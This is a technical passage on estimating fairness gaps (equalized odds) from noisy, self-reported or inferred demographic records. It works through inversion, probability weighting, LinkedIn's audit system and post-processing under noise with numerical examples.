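Dropping W from the classifier may not help. If the online applicants in group 1 are younger than the branch applicants, a classifier that uses age or length of credit history will still treat the misrecorded people differently. The lender would have to drop every feature that differs between online and branch applicants in group 1, or correct the form.

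### People who choose whether to report their group

A form with no preselected answer produces blanks instead of errors. An auditor might then compute true and false positive rates using only the people who answered. By Proposition 2 of Mozannar and colleagues, these rates approach the true ones when reporting is independent of the prediction within each group and label.

Let T = 1 if a person reports their group and T = 0 if not. The chance of reporting may depend on the person's features, label and group, but it must be above zero for everyone, and the reports must be true. The rate among those who report estimates Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y, T = 1). The proposition requires the independence condition with T in place of Z, which makes this probability equal to the true rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y). Omission helps here in the same way, because every predictor that uses only X meets the requirement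 if the chance of reporting depends only on A and Y.

Reporting can therefore be very uneven without distorting an audit for equalized odds. Suppose a group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default, and a classifier approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Suppose also that 60% of those who would repay report their group, but only 20% of those who would default do. On average, the reports then cover 60 people who would repay, of whom 48 are approved, and 20 who would default, of whom 4 are approved. The true and false positive rates among those who report are still 80% and 20%. But 65% of them are approved overall, compared with 50% of the whole group, so the uneven reporting would distort an audit for demographic parity.

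Low reporting rates make the estimates less precise. In the analysis by Mozannar and colleagues, precision depends on the smallest number of reports for any combination of group and label. If group 1 makes up a tenth of 10,000 applicants, half of its members would repay, and 6% of those report, the auditor must estimate the group's true positive rate from 30 people.

More responses will not correct the estimate if reporting depends on features that the predictor uses. The earlier classifier approves 40% of the online applicants in group 1 and 60% of the branch applicants. If 20% of the online applicants and 60% of the branch applicants report their group, the reports cover 25 online applicants, 10 of them approved, and 75 branch applicants, 45 of them approved. The estimated approval rate is then 0.55, while the true rate is 0.5. A larger pool of applicants who report at the same rates would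 reduce the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

An auditor can try to correct for this by modelling who reports. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, to work out which quantities an analyst can recover from incomplete data. The method assumes that the analyst knows the right graph. If the graph is wrong, the fairness of the resulting classifier may be unpredictable. For LinkedIn's voluntary survey, Osoba and colleagues rejected statistical correction partly because they would have had to recalibrate it for every AI system they tested. This fits the proposition, which relates reporting to one system's predictions, so reports that are representative for a job recommender may be unrepresentative for a tool that ranks candidates.

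### Checking the condition on a sample

The independence condition becomes testable if the lender knows A as well as Z, Y and Ŷ for some of its applicants. Awasthi and colleagues measure the violation by the largest value, over every ŷ, z, a and y, of the absolute difference between

Ŷ and Z are conditionally independent given A and Y if Pr(Ŷ = ŷ, Z = z | A = a, Y = y) equals Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) × Pr(Z = z | A = a, Y = y) for all values of ŷ, z, a and y.

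The first expression is the joint distribution of the prediction and the record within a group and label. The second is the product of their marginals, which equals the joint distribution if the prediction and the record are independent within that group and label. Over the whole population, the largest difference between the two expressions is zero exactly when the condition holds.

In the online form example, 75 of the 250 members of group 1 who would repay are both approved and recorded as group 1, a share of 0.3. Half of the 250 are approved and half are recorded as group 1, so the product of those two shares is 0.25 and the difference is 0.05. In group 0 everyone has the same record, so the difference is zero. The check therefore gives 0.05 for this label.

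It is more intuitive to compare error rates. The lender recorded the wrong group for 40% of the approved members of group 1 (50 of 125) and 60% of the rejected ones (75 of 125). Under the independence condition, these two percentages would be equal. Zhu and colleagues use a similar comparison in their bound on how far a measured gap can be from the true one. One term of the bound is zero when the error rates among people with a given prediction match those in their group as a whole.

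Small values of the check can still matter. When Ŷ and Z each take two values, the difference is the absolute within-group covariance, which can never exceed 0.25. The covariance equation then gives a limit on what a violation can hide. If the measured gap is zero and the check gives c, the true gap can be as large as

c / (p (1 − p) × |J|),

where p is the share of people in group 1 and J is the difference between the groups in the chance of being recorded as group 1, both among people with the label in question. With equal groups and 20% of records wrong in each, the denominator is 0.15, so a value of 0.03 leaves room for a hidden gap of 0.2. Awasthi and colleagues regard values of about that size on real data as rather small.

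The check also ignores the signs of the covariances. The fair classifier whose two covariances were 0.02 and −0.02 scores 0.02, although the covariances cancel and its measured gap is correct. An auditor who mainly cares about the gap should estimate the average within-group covariance, with its sign.

Small samples cause further trouble, because the auditor needs enough people in every combination of group and label. When the condition holds, the typical sampling error of the difference in a cell of n people is roughly

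√( r (1 − r) × e (1 − e) / n ),

where r is the cell's approval rate and e is the share of its records that are wrong. With r = 0.7, e = 0.2 and n = 25, this is 0.037, more than the 0.03 that could hide a gap of 0.2. It takes about 1,000 people in the cell to bring the error down to 0.006.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, leaves out groups with fewer than 25 people because their estimates are unstable. Tomar also notes that taking a maximum over many cells biases a statistic upward, even when the typical cell has 161 people. The independence check is such a maximum, so it will almost always be above zero in a sample, whether or not the condition holds. Tomar recommends publishing each audit figure next to a baseline from the same audit. For this check, the auditor can get a baseline by repeatedly shuffling the recorded groups among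 people with the same true group and label, recomputing the check each time. A value well above the shuffled ones is evidence of a violation, but a value among them may only mean that the sample is too small to show one.

Anyone who holds such a sample can also measure the true gap directly, since it contains A, Y and Ŷ, but the result may be imprecise. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a classifier that predicts whether a footballer earns more than the median wage. The protected attribute was nationality, English or German, and a second model guessed it from the player's name. The true gap averaged 0.14. Direct estimates from 100 players with known nationality were off by 0.084 on average, about the same as the 0.083 error from using the guessed nationalities.

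Even so, measuring the gap directly can be more informative than the check. Suppose a lender's full records show no gap in true positive rates, and the lender knows the true group for a random 250 applicants, half of whom would repay, with the two groups equally large. At approval rates of 0.8 and 0.6, a direct estimate of the true gap has a typical error of 0.08. The auditor could instead estimate the average within-group covariance and divide it by p (1 − p) × J to see how large a gap the records might fail to show. If 20% of the records are wrong, that estimate has a typical error of about 0.11, so the direct estimate is better. If only 10% are wrong, the error falls to 0.06, and the covariance estimate is better.

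## Measuring the true gap from noisy records

An auditor who knows that the independence and rank conditions hold can still draw the wrong conclusion from the records, because the guarantee covers only classifiers with exactly equal rates, which hardly any real classifier has. Audits instead set a tolerance, such as 0.05, and pass a classifier whose gap is smaller. But a gap of 0.05 between the recorded groups can correspond to a gap of 0.18 between the true groups. An auditor who knows the error rates of the records can calculate the true gap from the measured one.

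### How far the records shrink a gap

With two groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the shrinkage factor, 1 − α − β. Since 1 − α is the share of recorded group 1 that really belongs to group 1, and β is the share of recorded group 0 that does, the factor can also be written as

Pr(A = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y) − Pr(A = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y).

The factor that multiplies the true gap is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the measured gap is never larger than the true one in absolute value. A nonzero gap shrinks unless the records are perfect or perfectly reversed.

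In the running example, the factor is 0.6, so a classifier that just meets a tolerance of 0.05 on the records has a true gap of 0.083.

The factor is much smaller when one group is small. Suppose that only 50 of the 500 applicants who would repay belong to group 1, and that the lender still records 20% of each group wrongly. Recorded group 1 then contains 40 people from group 1 and 90 from group 0, so 31% of them truly belong to group 1. Recorded group 0 contains 360 people from group 0 and 10 from group 1, so only 3% of them truly belong to group 1. The factor is the difference between these two shares, 0.28. A true gap of 0.2 therefore appears as 0.056, and a measured gap of 0.05 corresponds to a true gap of about 0.18.

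In general, the factor is

J × p (1 − p) / (q (1 − q)),

where p is the share of people in group 1, q is the share recorded in it, and J is the difference between the groups in the chance of being recorded as group 1, all within one label. This is the earlier covariance equation with the within-group part set to zero. Mozannar and colleagues prove the same formula for randomised response, where J is 2π − 1. When the error rate is the same in both groups, it gives these factors:

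| Share of group 1 | 5% of records wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 2% | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

For a group that makes up 2% of the population, records that are 95% accurate hide almost three-quarters of a gap.

Noise can shrink the gap by a different factor for each label, because the mix of groups can differ between labels. Suppose that group 1 makes up 10% of the applicants who would repay and half of those who would default, and that the true gap is 0.2 in both true positive rates and false positive rates. If 20% of the group records are wrong, the auditor measures a gap of 0.056 in true positive rates and 0.12 in false positive rates, and may wrongly conclude that the classifier's main problem is false positives.

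With more than two groups, the shrinkage generally depends on which groups have the high and low rates, so no single factor applies. Randomised response over groups of equal size is an exception, because it multiplies every difference by π − π̄. For six such groups at ε = 1, this factor is 0.22, so a true gap of 0.2 appears as 0.045. Mozannar and colleagues also give an upper limit on the true gap for any number of groups, but it is loose. In the running example, the limit is 27 times the measured gap, while the true gap is 1.7 times the measured gap.

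Shrinkage affects the measured gap without changing the classifier's decisions, but training on randomised records can change the classifier itself. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (Makhlouf and Arcolezi, 2024) compares a model trained on true groups with one trained on randomised groups, testing both on the true groups. Its analysis assumes that each model predicts the majority label in its training data for every combination of group and features. Under this assumption, randomisation either reduces the gap in approvals among people with the same features or leaves it unchanged. Testing on randomised groups as well would mix this effect with shrinkage, and an experimenter might then credit the model with an improvement caused only by noise in the records.

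### Undoing the noise

To correct the measured rates, an auditor needs Y, Ŷ and Z for each person, and the noise matrix, which is the table of probabilities Pr(Z = z | A = a, Y = y). Mozannar and colleagues derive the correction for randomised response, but the algebra works for any known noise matrix that has an inverse. For each label:

1. Recover the true group shares. The recorded shares are the noise matrix times the true shares, so multiply the recorded shares by the inverse of the noise matrix. With two groups and the same error rate e in both, this reduces to p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e). In the running example q is 0.5 and e is 0.2, so p = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. In the version with a small group 1, q is 130 / 500 = 0.26, and p = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1.
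2. Use Bayes' rule to build the posterior matrix M from the noise matrix and these shares. In the running example its rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).
3. Multiply the measured rates by the inverse of M. The measured rates of 0.76 and 0.64 give

   r(0) = (0.8 × 0.76 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.6 = 0.8

   r(1) = (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.76) / 0.6 = 0.6.

4. Take the difference between the largest and the smallest rate. After doing this for both labels, the larger of the two differences is the equalized odds gap.

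The same calculation is easier to follow with head counts. The lender approved 190 people in recorded group 0 and 160 in recorded group 1. Multiplying these counts by the inverse of the noise matrix gives 200 and 150 approvals in the real groups. Dividing by the 250 members of each group gives the same approval rates as before, 0.8 and 0.6.

The procedure never identifies any individual's group, but it relies on the independence condition. The unfair classifier whose errors cancelled its gap had equal measured rates, so the inversion would wrongly return equal true rates instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

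### When the noise rate is wrong

Unless the records come from randomised response, someone has to estimate the error rate, and a wrong estimate makes the corrected gap wrong too. Suppose 20% of the lender's records are wrong. If the auditor assumes 10%, they divide the observed gap of 0.12 by 0.8 and get 0.15 instead of 0.2. If they assume 30%, they get 0.3.

The recorded data are of little use for choosing between such estimates. In the running example, every error rate from zero to 40% gives corrected true positive rates that are possible, and the corrected gap ranges from 0.12 to 0.6. If an auditor checks 100 records and finds 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 20% with a standard error of four percentage points. Within one standard error of that estimate, the corrected gap ranges from 0.18 to 0.23. If the measured gap is zero, the corrected gap is also zero at any error rate for which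 the noise matrix has an inverse.

Mistakes about the error rate matter more for small groups, because they also distort the group shares. In the version where group 1 makes up 10% of those who would repay, an auditor who assumes 10% errors concludes that the group makes up 20% of them and estimates the gap at 0.084, less than half the true value. One who assumes 25% errors concludes that the group has 10 members, of whom the classifier approved −3. An impossible result like this shows that the assumed rate is too high or the sample too small. An auditor who assumes too low a rate gets no such warning, and the classifier then looks fairer than it is.

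### How many records the correction needs

Inverting the posterior matrix magnifies sampling error as well as the gap. In Lemma 1, Mozannar and colleagues bound the error for randomised response. For a sample of n people and k groups, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated gap from group 0 lies within

√( ln(16/δ) / (2n) ) × 4C² / s²

of the true one, where s is the smallest share of the population in any combination of group and label. The lemma requires n to be at least 8 ln(8k/δ) / s, so that each recorded group probably contains at least half as many people as expected for each label.

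The factor with n shows the usual behaviour of averages: four times as many people halve the error. The δ inside the logarithm is the accepted chance of failure, and lowering it from 5% to 1% widens the bound by only 13%. The cost of privacy enters through

C = (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1),

which is the diagonal entry of the inverse noise matrix. It is close to 1 when ε is large and about (k − 1) / ε when ε is small. In the running example it is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33. The share s appears squared in the denominator, so a group half the size needs 16 times as many people for the same bound. Halving an already small ε has the same effect.

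The bound greatly overstates the sample size an audit needs. To keep the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the lender in the running example would need about 15 million applicants according to the bound, but about 7,000 according to a normal approximation for true positive rates. With the lender's 1,000 applicants, the corrected gap has a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.04 if the lender knew the true groups. When group 1 makes up only 10% of those who would repay, these errors rise to 0.16 and 0.07. A true gap of 0.2 would then be hard to tell from zero, even with a correct noise rate.

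The lemma also has different constants in the main text (4C²) and the appendix (4kC²). The extra k comes from a step that forces the groups' estimated rates to sum to one. True positive rates of different groups need not sum to one (0.8 and 0.6 sum to 1.4), and the paper notes that estimating gaps does not require this step. The appendix also prints a different formula for C, which would give 3 instead of 1.33 in the running example, although its proof uses the main text's formula. The proof bounds the error in a difference between two rates by twice the error in a single rate, but neither printed bound includes this factor of 2.

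### Weighting people by group probabilities

When an organisation has no records and infers groups from surnames and addresses, it has a probability for each person. An auditor can then count someone who has a 30% chance of belonging to group 1 as 0.3 of a member of group 1 and 0.7 of a member of group 0. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed this weighted estimator for demographic parity. The version for equalized odds uses only people with a given label:

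estimated rate of group a = Σᵢ wᵢ(a) × Ŷᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ(a), with wᵢ(a) = Pr(A = a | B = bᵢ, Y = y),

where B stands for the inputs to the probabilities, such as surname and address.

Weighting looks like a gentler version of inversion, but it rests on a different assumption. Chen, Kallus and colleagues work out its error in large samples. Applied within a label, their result is

estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1{A = a}, Ŷ | B, Y = y)] / Pr(A = a | Y = y),

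where 1{A = a} equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else, and the average is over people with label y. The error is zero if Ŷ is independent of A given B and Y. Among people with the same surname, address and label, the real group must say nothing about the decision. Inversion relies on the independence condition instead, which compares people with the same real group and label.

Three cases show how much the choice matters. The first is the running example, with the recorded group as the input B. The other two adapt examples from Chen, Kallus and colleagues, and assume that every applicant would repay. Both have a rich neighbourhood, with 70 residents in group 0 and 30 in group 1, and a poor neighbourhood with those numbers reversed. The auditor records everyone as belonging to their neighbourhood's majority group. In the second case, the lender approves everyone in the rich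 neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. In the third, it approves 70% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one.

| Case | True gap | Gap between recorded groups | After inversion | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Decision depends only on neighbourhood | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Decision depends on neighbourhood and group | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 0.18 |

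In the running example, the lender approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 within each recorded group, so the condition for weighting fails. Each person's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and weighting mixes the groups a second time. This multiplies the true gap of 0.2 by 0.6 twice, giving 0.072, whereas the unweighted records would give a closer estimate of 0.12. When the decision depends only on the neighbourhood, weighting is exact and inversion gives an impossible answer. In the third case, both conditions fail, and weighting overstates the gap because members of group 1 do better than their neighbours from group 0.

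If members of the disadvantaged group instead do worse than neighbours with the same surname, weighting understates the gap. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that this happens when black applicants are less likely to get a loan than their white counterparts, and that more data does not remove the error. A weighted audit is therefore least reliable when a lender treats similar people differently because of race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues found that, in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, weights based only on census tract gave smaller gaps in approval rates than applicants' reported race did.

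An auditor can guarantee the condition for weighting by including all the classifier's features among the inputs B. The features then determine the decision, so knowing the group adds no information about it. But the group probabilities must also be correct for those inputs. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) makes the related point that weighting needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 30% of the people given a 30% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it.

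For equalized odds the probabilities must take the label into account too. In Lemma 4, Mozannar and colleagues prove that weighting by Pr(A = a | X, Y) converges to the true rates. They warn that Pr(A = a | X) does not generally do so, unless the features identify the group completely. Suppose two neighbourhoods contain these people:

| Neighbourhood | Would repay, group 0 | Would repay, group 1 | Would default, group 0 | Would default, group 1 | Approved among those who would repay |
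|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 90% |
| South | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60% |

The lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, so the independence requirement holds. The true positive rates are 102 / 130 = 0.78 for group 0 and 48 / 70 = 0.69 for group 1. Counting everyone, whether or not they would repay, each neighbourhood is half group 0 and half group 1. Weights that ignore the label are therefore 0.5 for everyone, and both estimated rates are 0.75. The correct weights for group 1 among those who would repay are 0.2 in the north and 0.5 in the south, and they give the group's true rate of 0.69.

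The census tables behind BISG contain no data on loan repayment, so its weights don't depend on the label. Correcting them would require each group's repayment rate among people with the same surname and area, and estimating those rates also requires data on A.

### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn's production system, which Osoba and colleagues described in June 2026, weights people by group probabilities. It gives US members a probability for each of six racial and ethnic categories, using BISG and, for the few who answered a voluntary survey, their randomised answer as well. It then lowers probabilities above 0.825 by a small random amount, so that nobody can tell a survey answer from a confident guess. One team holds these probabilities and another holds the predictions and outcomes. Encryption lets the first team compute weighted sums without reading the outcomes, and lets the second decrypt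 only the group results.

The paper does not describe inverting the randomisation of the survey answers. At ε = 4.5 this matters little for large groups, since the shrinkage factor for six equally large groups is 0.94. It matters more for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of respondents, 52% of the people whose randomised answer names that group belong to another one, so a weight near 0.8 is too high. BISG uses only surname and ZIP code, while a ranking model uses many other features, so group membership may still be related to the prediction among people with the same surname and ZIP code.

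Osoba and colleagues write that weighting correctly handles members whose surnames and locations point to no particular group, but later write that many such members would pull measured disparities towards zero. The error formula shows how both statements can be true. Vague probabilities cause no bias if the group is unrelated to the prediction once surname and location are known, but otherwise they can hide part of the gap.

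One of the system's metrics, Equal Revocation of Opportunity, compares what the paper calls false positive rates. It divides a group's false positives by all members of the group, which estimates Pr(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0 | A = a), whereas equalized odds divides by only the members with Y = 0. LinkedIn's figure is therefore the false positive rate multiplied by the group's share of people with Y = 0, and it can differ between groups even if the classifier's error rates are equal across groups. The predecessor paper by Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, defines the metric the same way.

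Suppose that 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have Y = 0, and that a classifier wrongly flags 10% of these people in each group. The false positive rates are equal, but LinkedIn's metric gives 8% and 5% because it divides by all members of each group. If the classifier instead flags 5% of the people with Y = 0 in group 0 and 8% of those in group 1, the metric gives 4% for both groups and the violation goes undetected. LinkedIn could correct the denominator by having the second team encrypt an indicator of Y = 0 instead of the 1 that the general method uses for every member, but the weights would still not depend on the label. The paper already specifies the correct denominator for another metric that LinkedIn has designed but not deployed.

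The main validation checks whether the encrypted arithmetic works. Osoba and colleagues simulated 40,000 ranked lists with known differences in relevance between neighbouring ranks, and the system recovered each difference to within 0.0003. They drew the group probabilities at random, independently of the outcomes, so the correct answer was the same for every pair of groups. Even meaningless weights would have passed, so the test gives no evidence about bias from weighting.

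Two other checks involve real members. LinkedIn compared BISG with the survey answers and found that adding first names made no meaningful difference, while leaving out location worsened the estimates for smaller groups. But the people who answered the survey may not resemble other members. The team also estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of black members were in senior roles. An earlier analysis based only on survey answers put these shares at 34.6% and 33.4%. Both analyses found a higher share among white members, but they cover different populations, so comparing them cannot show how accurately the system measures the gap.

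The published production results come from tests of two ranking systems, and neither test measures equalized odds. The first checked whether a system that ranks members placed people from historically marginalised groups too high or too low relative to those ranked next to them, and found no significant bias in the top six positions. The second compared recommendation quality across the six categories and found overlapping confidence intervals. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that these intervals reflect sampling error but not errors in BISG. Requiring intervals not to overlap is also a demanding standard. If two groups' rates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the measured gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test of the difference would detect it at 2.8. A gap that weighting has already shrunk must exceed this higher threshold before the system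 reports a disparity.

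## Predictors that use the noisy attribute

Inverting the noise matrix relies on the independence condition, which randomised response guarantees only for predictors that ignore the recorded group Z. If a predictor takes Z as an input, equal rates over Z and equal rates over A no longer imply each other. Such predictors are common because a standard way to enforce equalized odds is to apply a different decision rule to each group, which requires looking up every applicant's recorded group.

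### Fair on one attribute, unfair on the other

Mozannar and colleagues prove that the equivalence fails in both directions by constructing two predictors. Suppose that 80% of reports are true and that group 1 makes up a quarter of the people with a given label. For 400 such people, the construction gives these counts:

| True group | Recorded as | People | Approved by the record-fair predictor | Approved by the group-fair predictor |
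|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Z = 0 | 240 | 130 | 150 |
| A = 0 | Z = 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1 | Z = 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1 | Z = 1 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

The record-fair predictor approves 130 of the 260 people recorded as group 0 and 70 of the 140 recorded as group 1, so both measured rates are 0.5. Its true rates are 0.43 for group 0 (130 of 300) and 0.70 for group 1 (70 of 100). The group-fair predictor approves half of each true group, but its measured rates are 0.58 for group 0 and 0.36 for group 1. An auditor using the records would therefore pass the record-fair predictor, which is unfair to the true groups, and fail the group-fair one. Both predictors can follow the same pattern for the other label, so the example covers both labels, as equalized odds requires.

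The noise is random and the posterior matrix has full column rank, so only the independence condition fails. It fails because both predictors approve only people whose records are correct. In group 0, for example, the record-fair predictor approves 54% of people with correct records and no one else.

The example needs groups of unequal size, because with equal groups the two predictors are identical and fair on both attributes. As group 1 gets smaller, the record-fair predictor can become much worse. In each recorded group, it approves only members of the true group that has the majority there, and approves enough of them to bring the recorded group's overall rate to 0.5. If group 1 makes up 10% of the people with the label, group 0 has the majority in both recorded groups. The predictor then rejects every member of group 1, while both measured rates stay at 0.5.

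A lender is unlikely to build either predictor by accident. Both treat people with the same recorded group differently depending on their true group, so the features X would have to reveal A, and a lender with such features would have little need for Z. The construction still rules out a general guarantee for predictors that use Z. A more realistic failure can occur when a lender applies a well-known algorithm to a classifier and noisy group records.

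### Post-processing on noisy records

Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that takes a finished classifier and changes some of its outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on the group. It leaves the training of the classifier alone. With two groups it works like this:

1. From data on Y, Ŷ and the group, estimate each group's true and false positive rates.
2. For each group, choose the share of approvals to keep and the share of rejections to turn into approvals. This makes four probabilities.
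3. Among all choices that give both groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, take the one with the lowest expected loss, such as the lowest share of wrong decisions. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
4. For each new applicant, look up Ŷ and the group, and draw the final decision with the chosen probability.

If we plot a group's false positive rate against its true positive rate, the pairs that the method can reach form a parallelogram. Its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), the classifier's own pair, and the pair it would have if all its decisions were reversed. A fair predictor must lie where the two groups' parallelograms overlap, and the linear program finds the best point there.

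In the running example, the classifier's pairs are (0, 0.8) for group 0 and (0, 0.6) for group 1. If the lender knew A, the best common point would be (0, 0.6). The lender would keep 75% of the approvals in group 0 and all of those in group 1, and reverse no rejections. Wrong decisions would rise from 15% to 20% of applicants, because the lender would turn away 50 more creditworthy members of group 0.

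The lender has only Z. The measured true positive rates are 0.76 for Z = 0 and 0.64 for Z = 1, so the algorithm keeps 0.64 / 0.76, or 84%, of the approvals where Z = 0 and all of them where Z = 1. Both recorded groups now have a true positive rate of 0.64. Of the 200 creditworthy members of group 0 whom the classifier approved, 160 are recorded as Z = 0, and about 135 of them keep their approval. The other 40 are recorded as Z = 1 and all keep theirs, which leaves about 175 approvals out of 250, a rate of 0.70. In group 1, the lender misrecorded 30 of the approved creditworthy people as Z = 0, and about 25 of them keep their approval. Together with the 120 who were recorded correctly, they give group 1 a rate of 0.58.

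The true gap has fallen from 0.2 to 0.118, while the measured gap is zero. Correcting the measured rates with the right error rate still gives a gap of zero, because inverting the posterior matrix leaves equal rates equal. Mozannar and colleagues warn that naive use of fair learning methods on private records can create an "illusion of non-discrimination". Their version of post-processing instead constrains the rates over A, which requires knowing the noise rate.

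### Noisy records in training, true groups at deployment

Awasthi and colleagues study a case in which the organisation chooses the four probabilities using Z but applies them using A. This can happen when the training data come from an unreliable source but the organisation can ask new applicants about their group or easily verify it, which the paper suggests is usual in hiring.

In the running example, the lender would keep 84% of approvals for true members of group 0 and all approvals for group 1. The true positive rates would be 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1, a gap of 0.074. The table compares the options.

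| Group used to choose the probabilities | Group used to apply them | Rate, group 0 | Rate, group 1 | True gap | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-processing | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 15.0% |
| A | A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 20.0% |
| Z | A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.074 | 18.2% |
| Z | Z | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.118 | 18.0% |

Even with accurate group data at deployment, a gap remains because the algorithm fitted the rule to the noisy groups. The true groups have rates of 0.8 and 0.6, but noise makes the classifier look fairer than it is, with rates of 0.76 and 0.64. The algorithm therefore keeps 84% of approvals in the group with the higher rate, when equalizing the true rates would require keeping only 75%.

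This is consistent with the equivalence between fairness over Z and over A, because the deployed predictor is unfair over both. It uses only Ŷ, A and a random draw, so it satisfies the independence condition, and Mozannar and colleagues correctly remark that fairness over Z is therefore enough for fairness over A in this setting. But its measured rates over Z are 0.66 and 0.61. The algorithm equalized the measured rates of a different predictor, which applies the same probabilities to the recorded groups.

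### The guarantee and its proof

Awasthi and colleagues prove that post-processing in this setting never increases the gap in either rate, under two assumptions:

- The original prediction Ŷ satisfies the independence condition.
- For each label, the two groups' chances of being misrecorded add up to at most 1, and neither chance equals 1.

The second assumption allows very inaccurate records. It holds even if 45% of each group have the wrong record, since the sum is then 0.9. It rules out records where members of group 0 are more likely than members of group 1 to have Z = 1.

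The paper also shows that the remaining gap is at most (α + β) times the original gap, where α + β is one minus the shrinkage factor. In the running example, α + β is 0.4 and the bound is 0.08, close to the actual gap of 0.074.

The published proof works through the solution of the linear program, but the fairness constraint alone is enough. Fix a label, and let s(g) be the share of rejections that the rule for group g reverses, and d(g) the share of approvals it keeps minus s(g). Applied to people with approval rate r, the rule gives them a new rate of s(g) + d(g) × r. Training makes the new rates of the recorded groups equal:

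s(0) + d(0) × m(0) = s(1) + d(1) × m(1).

At deployment, the same rules apply to the true groups, whose rates are r(0) and r(1). The remaining gap, group 1 minus group 0, is

s(1) + d(1) × r(1) − s(0) − d(0) × r(0).

Subtracting the training equation removes the s terms and leaves

d(1) × (r(1) − m(1)) + d(0) × (m(0) − r(0)).

Because recorded group 1 contains a share α of group 0, r(1) − m(1) equals α × (r(1) − r(0)). Likewise, m(0) − r(0) equals β × (r(1) − r(0)). Therefore,

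remaining gap = (α × d(1) + β × d(0)) × original gap.

Each d is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the factor in front can't exceed α + β in absolute value. The second assumption makes α + β at most 1. In the running example, d(0) is 0.84 and d(1) is 1, which gives 0.368 × 0.2 = 0.074.

The formula also shows how little post-processing achieves for a small group. When group 1 makes up 10% of those who would repay and 20% of each group's records are wrong, α is 0.69 and β is 0.03. The algorithm keeps 93% of approvals in group 0, and the true gap falls only from 0.2 to 0.144, so 72% of the disparity remains even though the lender has the correct group for every new applicant.

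### Accuracy under noise

Training on noisy data usually makes the final decisions more accurate, because the algorithm changes the classifier less and leaves part of the gap in place. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for a balanced case like the running example, in which each combination of group and label contains a quarter of the people. The recorded group must be wrong for the same proportion of people in each combination, and for at most half. Within each group, the classifier must also be more likely to approve people who would repay than people who would default. Under these conditions and the independence condition, training on Z never gives more errors than training on A. In the table, the error rate is 18.2% with Z and 20% with A.

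Awasthi and colleagues first conjectured that this held much more widely, but their simulations showed otherwise. In one, the error rate rose from 40% to 40.7% when 5% of the records were wrong. They ran 20 more simulations, without choosing the parameters systematically, and a small amount of noise raised the error rate in four of them. They leave open which conditions guarantee the result in general.

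### When post-processing widens the gap

If either assumption fails, some classifier ends up less fair than it started. The simpler case is when most records are wrong. If 80% of the lender's records are wrong, group 1 has the higher measured rate, so the algorithm keeps only 84% of group 1's approvals. Applied to the true groups, this lowers group 1's rate from 0.6 to 0.51 while group 0 stays at 0.8, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.29.

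Far fewer errors can do harm when they violate the independence condition. In the earlier example by Awasthi and colleagues, the data record the wrong group for 15% of group 0's wrongly rejected members, or about 5% of its qualified members. These errors make true positive rates of 0.65 and 0.6 look like 0.69 and 0.57.

The algorithm therefore keeps 83% of the approvals in group 0. The group's true rate falls to 0.54, while group 1 stays at 0.6. The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.06, and the classifier now disadvantages the group it used to favour. Applying the rule to Z instead of A would give the same result here, because everyone the classifier approves has a correct record. If each group had 250 qualified members, 13 misplaced records would be enough to cause this reversal.

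Random errors make the algorithm undercorrect, but these errors exaggerated the gap and made it overcorrect. An organisation that suspects errors of this kind is better off not adjusting the classifier. Awasthi and colleagues give the same advice whenever a practitioner expects either assumption to fail.

### Experiments on real data

The first experiment by Awasthi and colleagues uses the Drug Consumption dataset, which records the demographics, personality scores and drug use of 1,885 people. For each of 15 drugs, one model predicts whether a person has used it in the past decade. A second model guesses the protected attribute, gender, from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness, and is wrong 40% of the time. The two models share no features, so the independence condition is plausible but not guaranteed.

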